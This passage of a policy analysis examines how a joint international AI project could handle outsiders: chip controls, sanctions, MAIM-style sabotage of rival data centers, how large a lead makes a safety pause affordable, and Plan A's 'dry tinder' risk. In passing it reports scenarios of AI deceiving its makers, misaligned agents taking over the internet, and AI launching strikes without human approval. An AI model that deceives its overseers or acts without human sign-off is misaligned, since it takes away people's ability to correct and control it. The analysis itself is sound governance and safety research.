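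Denying outsiders compute is most useful if the project needs only a few years. Suppose denial cuts an outsider's compute from a tenth of the project's to a hundredth. If methods improve threefold a year, the outsider would need 4.2 years to catch up instead of 2.1. That is enough for a project that needs three years of caution, but not for one that needs ten. Within ten years the outsider may also have its own chip factories, in which case the members could not cut it off again.

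Belfield acknowledges that controls encourage smuggling, domestic chipmaking and research into methods that need less compute. In 2024 he considered smuggling fairly insignificant and Chinese self-sufficiency "years if not decades away". Smuggling has since become a major source of China's chips, and Huawei's output is growing quickly, although the company still depends on foreign memory.

A conditional agreement should push outsiders toward self-sufficiency less than a flat ban does, because a state that accepts inspection can buy the chips it needs. It could have the opposite effect if the chips had an off-switch under foreign control. Belfield expects large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their access. He also expects critics to call the arrangement unfair, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing states into those allowed to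 have a dangerous capability and those that are not.

### Punishing states that build anyway

If these measures fail, Scher and colleagues would give a member accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions.

If anyone tried to build superintelligence, whether a member or not, states would normally begin with trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the work, seize the chips or bomb the data centers. The attacking state would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

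A state leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

The precedents are not very encouraging. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Since the strikes came 15 years after the worm, the sabotage evidently delayed the program without ending it. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

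These threats would also be harder to justify for a joint project than under MIRI's draft, which would forbid everyone to build superintelligence, including the states that enforce the ban. The members of an exclusive project would be threatening to bomb others for work they were doing themselves, and the others might threaten them in return.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states already face such threats without any treaty. If one state came close to a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the system, so they would sabotage its project before it finished. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

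A state would escalate its attacks in steps, first spying on its rival, then secretly tampering with training runs or stealing model weights. After that, it might openly attack data centers or their power plants, first with software and then with missiles. The last step would be wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

MAIM relieves the pressure on a joint project, because an outsider that expects sabotage has less hope of finishing first. But outsiders can also sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an international "CERN for AI" as a variant of the monopoly strategy they oppose, so an exclusive project could not expect to escape sabotage just because it had many members.

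The nuclear analogy is weak because a nuclear power can wait and still retaliate after an attack, while a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes. It may therefore attack on suspicion. Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce this danger through inspections, possibly by AI systems that examine a facility's code and report only whether it is creating a forbidden model, an idea they call speculative.

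It is also unclear what would justify an attack. They want rivals to explain their escalation steps in advance and to leave ordinary AI services alone, but they call setting thresholds a "wicked" problem, one with no settled solution. A developer could advance in small steps, none alarming enough to provoke a strike.

A state might try to protect its data centers by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that construction would take three to five times as long and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars, while insiders and hackers could still get in. They also suggest an understanding not to fortify data centers, similar to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses. These arguments are good for giant data centers but less convincing for a covert program that spreads its chips over dozens of ordinary buildings, since its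 rivals would have to find them all.

The most serious objection is that an attack on an American or Chinese data center is an attack on a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep data centers away from cities and rely where possible on cyberattacks, many of which would look like ordinary faults. But a government whose training run fails by accident may then suspect sabotage and blame a rival. Tampering could also leave a hidden flaw in a model that its owner goes on to use.

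Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the MAIM standoff to last for decades. At best, it could give a project time to reach a more stable agreement.

### Whether the project itself starts a race

Founding a powerful closed project may make outsiders race harder. Hendrycks and colleagues object to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence for this reason, arguing that satellites would easily spot it and that China would not wait quietly for the United States to finish and dictate terms. Belfield, writing about national projects in general, similarly argues that a rival that cannot win the race can only accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten force or other coercion.

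He thinks an allied project would alarm rivals less. A government planning a surprise attack would first have to persuade its allies, and would struggle to do so in secret. The members would also produce risk assessments and test results for one another, and could show edited versions to adversaries. This would reassure rivals less if the American government made all the decisions, as Belfield expects. China might then see little difference between an allied project and a national one, especially if the allies were still denying it chips.

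A merger can provoke outsiders and still reduce the overall pressure. Suppose a leading developer's competitors have a combined 4 percent chance per month of finishing first, with 3 points from companies that would join a merger and 1 from a state that would not. With the earlier values of R and D (0.2 and 0.6), the pressure is 1.6 points a month. If the merger frightens the excluded state into working harder and its chance rises to 2.5 percent, the pressure still falls to 1 point. But if the state also becomes more reckless and D rises to 0.84, the pressure returns to its pre-merger level of 1.6 points.

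The objection is therefore strongest when the merger absorbs few close competitors, or when its founders announce that they want permanent superiority. Belfield's plan to start with a pilot and expand in stages would give rivals more time to negotiate before they felt forced to respond.

### Which instrument suits which outsider

The best approach depends on what the outsider wants and what it would need from the project's members.

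| Outsider | Most suitable instrument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers such as the Netherlands and South Korea | Admission | They can demand a say in decisions |
| Bridge powers | Admission, or guaranteed access to models | They fear that the project will cut them off |
| China, outside an allied project | Payment in return for limits on both sides, with chip controls in reserve | It may refuse to come second once a decisive system is near |
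| Gulf states | Chip sales that depend on inspection | They may keep control of chips they already have |
| Sanctioned states | Denial of chips | They can adapt open-weight models |
| A member's covert program | Threat of sanctions, and of force as a last resort | Inspectors have to find it first |
| Open-weight developers | Payment to sell access instead of publishing, or rules agreed with their governments | Nobody can recall weights already published |
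| Companies and researchers who move | Paid work at home, and no chips for the haven | They may join a state that already has chips |

A project can first offer a state membership or payment, then impose chip controls if the state refuses. If the project starts with controls, the state may build its own chip industry, which would make a later offer of chips much less valuable.

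## How large a lead makes caution affordable

A joint project can gain time by admitting outsiders, paying them or keeping chips from them. How much time it needs depends on how long its members want to be careful and how far ahead they already are. The size of their lead is hard to agree on because it can look tiny or enormous depending on the measure.

### Why measures of a lead disagree

The United States barely leads China on test scores. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put Anthropic's best model 2.7 percent ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed".

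Most time estimates of the U.S. lead over China are around half a year. PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* collected several in January. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had said three to six months, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said six. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought a Chinese company would match the best new American model in six to 18 months.

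The lead in compute is much larger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one, and the Institute for Progress puts it at 16 to one. It may also be growing. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, an analysis that Anthropic cites forecasts that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027.

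These figures can all be correct. A percentage lead on a test doesn't convert to a fixed number of months, because models with similar scores on an easy test can differ more on a hard one. For instance, DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on well-known mathematics problems but not on a private programming test.

A lead in compute converts only roughly into a lead in time. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier examples, a ninefold advantage equals a lead of between ten and eleven months. The observed lag is shorter because Chinese developers learn from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published on December 3, estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not do this. ChinaTalk calls the practice "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind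 the leader. It includes distillation, spying, reading blog posts and hearing ideas at parties.

The lead in time is the most useful measure for a project that wants to hold back one finished model. Compute matters more in a long contest. Parrack argues that as AI improves, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so an advantage in chips increasingly becomes an advantage in speed.

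### When a pause fits inside a lead

Suppose a project pauses for a time P before finishing a dangerous system. Afterwards it needs a time F to resume work and finish. Its directors also allow a margin, M, because they may learn late how far an outsider has got. If the nearest outsider could have an equivalent system at time A, counted from the start of the pause, the pause is affordable when

P + F + M < A.

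This test is cruder than the delay rule because it treats the risk of being overtaken as zero before A and unacceptable afterwards. But directors can apply it without estimating monthly probabilities.

If the project has a lead of L over an outsider that works at the project's normal speed, the outsider needs F + L to finish. F then cancels out, and the longest pause the project can take is L − M. F matters if the project restarts slowly, for instance because its staff have left or other users have taken its chips.

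F may also include work after the system exists. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a plan for a responsible company that leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months. The company would pause once its AI could take over AI research, and spend most of its lead making that AI trustworthy. It would save some of the lead because the AI would need time to build its own successors safely.

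P should measure how long the pause delays the dangerous capability, which may be much less than how long one activity stops. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project modeled the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November. The model predicts that dangerous capabilities will arrive only two or three days later, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

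He expects more from a waiting period before each new model may help with AI research. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait. Keeping this up would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for legislation, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from wide ranges. A measure that delays the project so little uses up little of its lead, so even a company with close rivals can adopt it, but it also gives little extra time for safety work.

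### How much time safety work might need

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, but that today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He also fears that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months, so a slowdown would have to start soon.

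Amodei's slowdown of a year or two would use up more than the present American lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and he wants tighter controls on chips, theft and distillation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete pause partly because of this risk. But if China would be 13 to 14 months behind without copying, even perfect protection against it would barely cover a one-year slowdown.

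Lifland thinks a lead of a year or two is too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI systems helping with the research, and concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by how much time political will could buy:

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
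|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading company that spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is otherwise racing | Very little |

These times are what different degrees of cooperation might make available. They do not show that ten years would be enough or that nine months would be too few. But according to the roadmap for a company in the position of Plan C, the most likely outcome is arguably still that misaligned AI takes over.

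According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Plan C is roughly the situation in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. China is about six months behind the leading American company until its spies steal one of the company's models. By October 2027 the gap is about two months, and a committee must decide whether to stop using an AI that seems to be deceiving its makers. In one ending the committee keeps using it, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the government gives the company most of its American rivals' chips, which lets it slow down without losing its lead. The second ending is close to the argument for a merger, although the scenario's numbers are assumptions.

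Plan A's ten years balance the safety gained from slower AI development against the dangers of waiting. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so that safety research and governments can keep up. The dangers of waiting set the upper limit. Besides cheating and cheaper technology, Astral Codex Ten mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Advanced AI might help prevent both, so each year of delay leaves the world exposed to them for longer.

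None of these figures is based on measurements of how long safety research takes. They range from one year to ten mostly because people disagree about how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe, and a project's directors would have to choose the length of a pause before that disagreement was settled.

### Three outsiders compared

The table applies the condition to a project that is three months from finishing a system. The margins are invented, based on the assumption that the project learns of an open-weight developer's progress within a month and a rival power's within two, but could take two years to discover how far a covert program has got.

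| Nearest outsider | Arrives after (A) | Margin (M) | Longest affordable pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight developer four months behind | 7 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| Rival power six and a half months behind | 9.5 months | 2 months | 4.5 months |
| The same power, if it can no longer draft | 16.5 months | 2 months | 11.5 months |
| Covert program with 1/400 of the compute | 6 years | 2 years | 3 years 9 months |

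The last row assumes that methods improve threefold a year and reach the program immediately. It also allows about seven months for the program to match the progress the project makes while finishing.

The open-weight developer sets the tightest limit on how long an allied project can spend on caution. A project that needed six months of testing would not have the time, however well it guarded against China's secret programs. The first two rows overlap, since most of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, and the difference between the rows is partly a matter of measurement. Under the eight-month estimate of the open-weight lag, the first row would allow seven months, and the rival power would set the tightest limit instead.

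If China and the open-weight developers came under the agreement, the covert program would become the project's closest outside competitor. The project could then take Amodei's year or two, but not ten years. To take the decade in Plan A, the members would also have to slow the discovery of new methods and keep some of those methods from leaking. By the earlier arithmetic, this could keep a covert program from catching up for more than 20 years.

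The result for the covert program is sensitive to the assumptions. If methods improved 16-fold a year, the program would arrive after about two and a half years, and the pause the joint project could take would shrink to three months. Detecting the program after one year instead of two would give the project another year, four times the length of that pause. The calculation would not apply if the program had stolen weights.

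### How a lead shrinks during a pause

If the project stops completely and an outsider continues at full speed, the lead shrinks by a month every month. It can shrink faster if the outsider works harder once it sees a chance to win, hires researchers left idle by the pause, or steals a finished model while its owner is still testing it.

ChinaTalk argues that caution would shrink the American lead less than this suggests, because a follower that copies the leader slows down when the leader does. If copying is worth about six months of progress to China, and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The true gap might then stay the same or widen.

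Ending drafting would increase China's lag only once, perhaps from six or seven months to 13 or 14. After that, the lag would depend on China's own research and chips. In ChinaTalk's example, American research continues while the models are held back. A project that also stopped its research would at first lose less than a month of its lead for each month it stopped, and later close to a full month.

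Cutting compute would use up less of a developer's lead than stopping. At 12-fold growth a year, a developer that gave up half its compute would face a one-time delay of a little over three months. ChinaTalk expects restrictions of this kind to shrink the US lead but not eliminate it, and concludes that the United States may not need a deal with China to regulate AI.

That conclusion is plausible for measures that take a few months, but less so for the many years Lifland describes. It also depends on how the chips are divided. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. By Berg and Ho's estimate, a merger would multiply the largest American project's compute by four or five. Even with a national advantage of nine to one, a single American company would therefore have only about twice as much compute as a united China, which would give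 it a lead of little more than three months. That short lead is one of the better arguments for a merger among allies.

The roadmap describes a situation in which the American frontrunner could slow down and lose almost none of its lead. If security is so bad that China advances mainly on stolen models and methods, the frontrunner controls how fast both advance. It could then go only as fast as China would have gone without stealing. This strategy fails if China has been hiding work of its own.

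### Why a few months may count for more later

The same lead in months can represent very different amounts of progress. Suppose an outsider is seven months behind when AI systems begin to do most of the research, making it ten times as fast. If only the project has and uses such systems, it makes almost six years of ordinary progress in seven months, and the outsider may never catch up. If the project pauses and the outsider gets equivalent systems, perhaps by theft, the outsider can close the seven-month gap in three weeks.

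In *AI 2027*, research is about 50 times as fast as normal when the committee meets, so a two-month lead equals roughly eight years of ordinary progress. The choice looks desperate to the committee's members because giving up the lead could mean losing the whole contest.

But safety researchers can use the new systems too, so the same months are also worth more to them. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* therefore advises a company with a short lead to save most of it until AI can do safety research, when each month of pause achieves more. The benefit is limited because people have to understand and check the results. A company that follows this advice also accepts some risk before it pauses, and one with a larger lead could pause earlier.

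It is not yet clear that progress will speed up so much. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. IFP says fully automated research might only maintain the present pace, or might produce jumps as large as Mythos every week or even every day. Because the second possibility would leave little time to react, IFP wants the United States to extend its lead beforehand through tighter chip controls and better security.

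### Warning time in nuclear agreements

Nuclear planners have long designed agreements around the time between a violation and a usable weapon. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the US State Department published in March 1946, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. The report did not rely on inspections alone to stop states that ran such plants themselves from making bombs. Under its plan, any such national plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

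The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized those on its territory, everyone would see. It would still have to make bombs, which would give other countries time to respond, and they would have plants on their territory too. The plan accepted that a state might break the agreement and tried to keep it from gaining a decisive advantage. The United States presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

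The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for at least a year's warning. They measured this as "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, which had been two or three months. The deal lengthened it by limiting Iran's working centrifuges to about 5,000 and its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. Turning the uranium into a weapon would have taken more time.

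After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits. In July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough fissile material for a nuclear weapon, at one or two weeks. A joint AI project that planned on ten years of caution would have to allow for its own agreement failing as quickly.

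Finke proposes four months' notice for leaving a treaty, which is shorter than in nearly three-quarters of the 86 agreements he compares it with. He assumes that the American lead in AI is about seven months, so a year's warning would be longer than the entire lead. He also assumes that signatories have no reliable way to detect an outsider's new chips in advance.

Breakout time is also harder to hold steady for AI, because better methods let the same chips do more each year, whereas a centrifuge keeps enriching uranium at about the same rate. Suppose inspectors allow a state just enough chips that it would need 12 months to train a forbidden system. If methods improve threefold a year, the state would need four months after one year and about 40 days after two. The inspectors could keep breakout time at 12 months only by removing two-thirds of the remaining chips every year.

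### The "dry tinder" objection

Plan A instead lets the number of chips grow. Tom Davidson criticizes this in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, comparing the plan to people who stop a fire outside their city and then fill the city with flammable structures to study fire. If the deal collapsed, the countries would start racing with far more chips than they had when the deal began.

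The plan slows software development from about 2030, but the world's compute still grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Two tenfold increases would therefore make an explosion in 2033 about 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and four would make one in 2040 about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

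These numbers are sensitive to the fivefold estimate. If speed grew only with the square root of compute, the rule that seemed to fit the group's covert program, the explosion would still be ten times as fast in 2033, taking only about five weeks, and 100 times as fast in 2040, taking only about four days.

Besides chips, a cheater could immediately use any published methods that the members had considered too dangerous. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to begin an intelligence explosion. If each feared that another might finish one within a week, it would have a reason to start first.

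Plan A would also reduce the American lead. Davidson puts the United States' share of the world's compute at 80 percent before the deal and China's at 8 percent. By 2040 the shares are 35 and 20 percent. By the rough conversion used earlier, the American advantage in compute falls from about 11 months to less than three. If a race then ran 25 times as fast, a three-month lead would shrink to three or four days, too short for a pause of any useful length.

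How much this matters depends on the danger without a deal. If an ordinary intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one can hardly be worse, but the extra chips could make things much worse if the default were a slower course with a 10 percent risk of extinction.

The AI Futures Project proposes letting each side destroy the other's compute. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would work only while China kept sending them encrypted permission. China would put its data centers in Canada on the same terms. Either government would lose its chips before it could finish a secret intelligence explosion, which should deter it from starting one.

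Davidson doubts that this would work quickly or reliably enough. If detection took several days, the explosion might already be over, or the cheater might have copied its new models to a safe place. The cheater might also have disabled the off-switches and sent troops to defend the sites. With three powers, at least one would have to trust a rival to punish a cheater on its behalf.

Davidson worries most that the victim would choose not to strike. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here the same fear would protect the cheater, because if China destroyed American data centers, it would expect to lose its own. China would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of the economy. A leader who hesitated for a few days could be too late. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems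 carry out the attack without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but one false alarm could then destroy much of the world's industry.

One reader who replied to Forethought thinks good enough verification of compute could solve most of these problems. Verification could shorten the time to detection and perhaps make the off-switches harder to disable, but it could not make a government willing to wreck its own economy.

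Davidson leans toward the opposite order, starting with a ban on new chips and slow progress in software. He admits that this has drawbacks. Large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small, efficient ones that do not, and new methods leak to covert programs more easily than chips do. The reader adds that progress in software is harder to predict and govern. But if the members started with software and it went badly, they could still add chips, whereas if they started with chips and found that they could not police them, they would have to persuade one another to destroy data centers and factories worth trillions of dollars.
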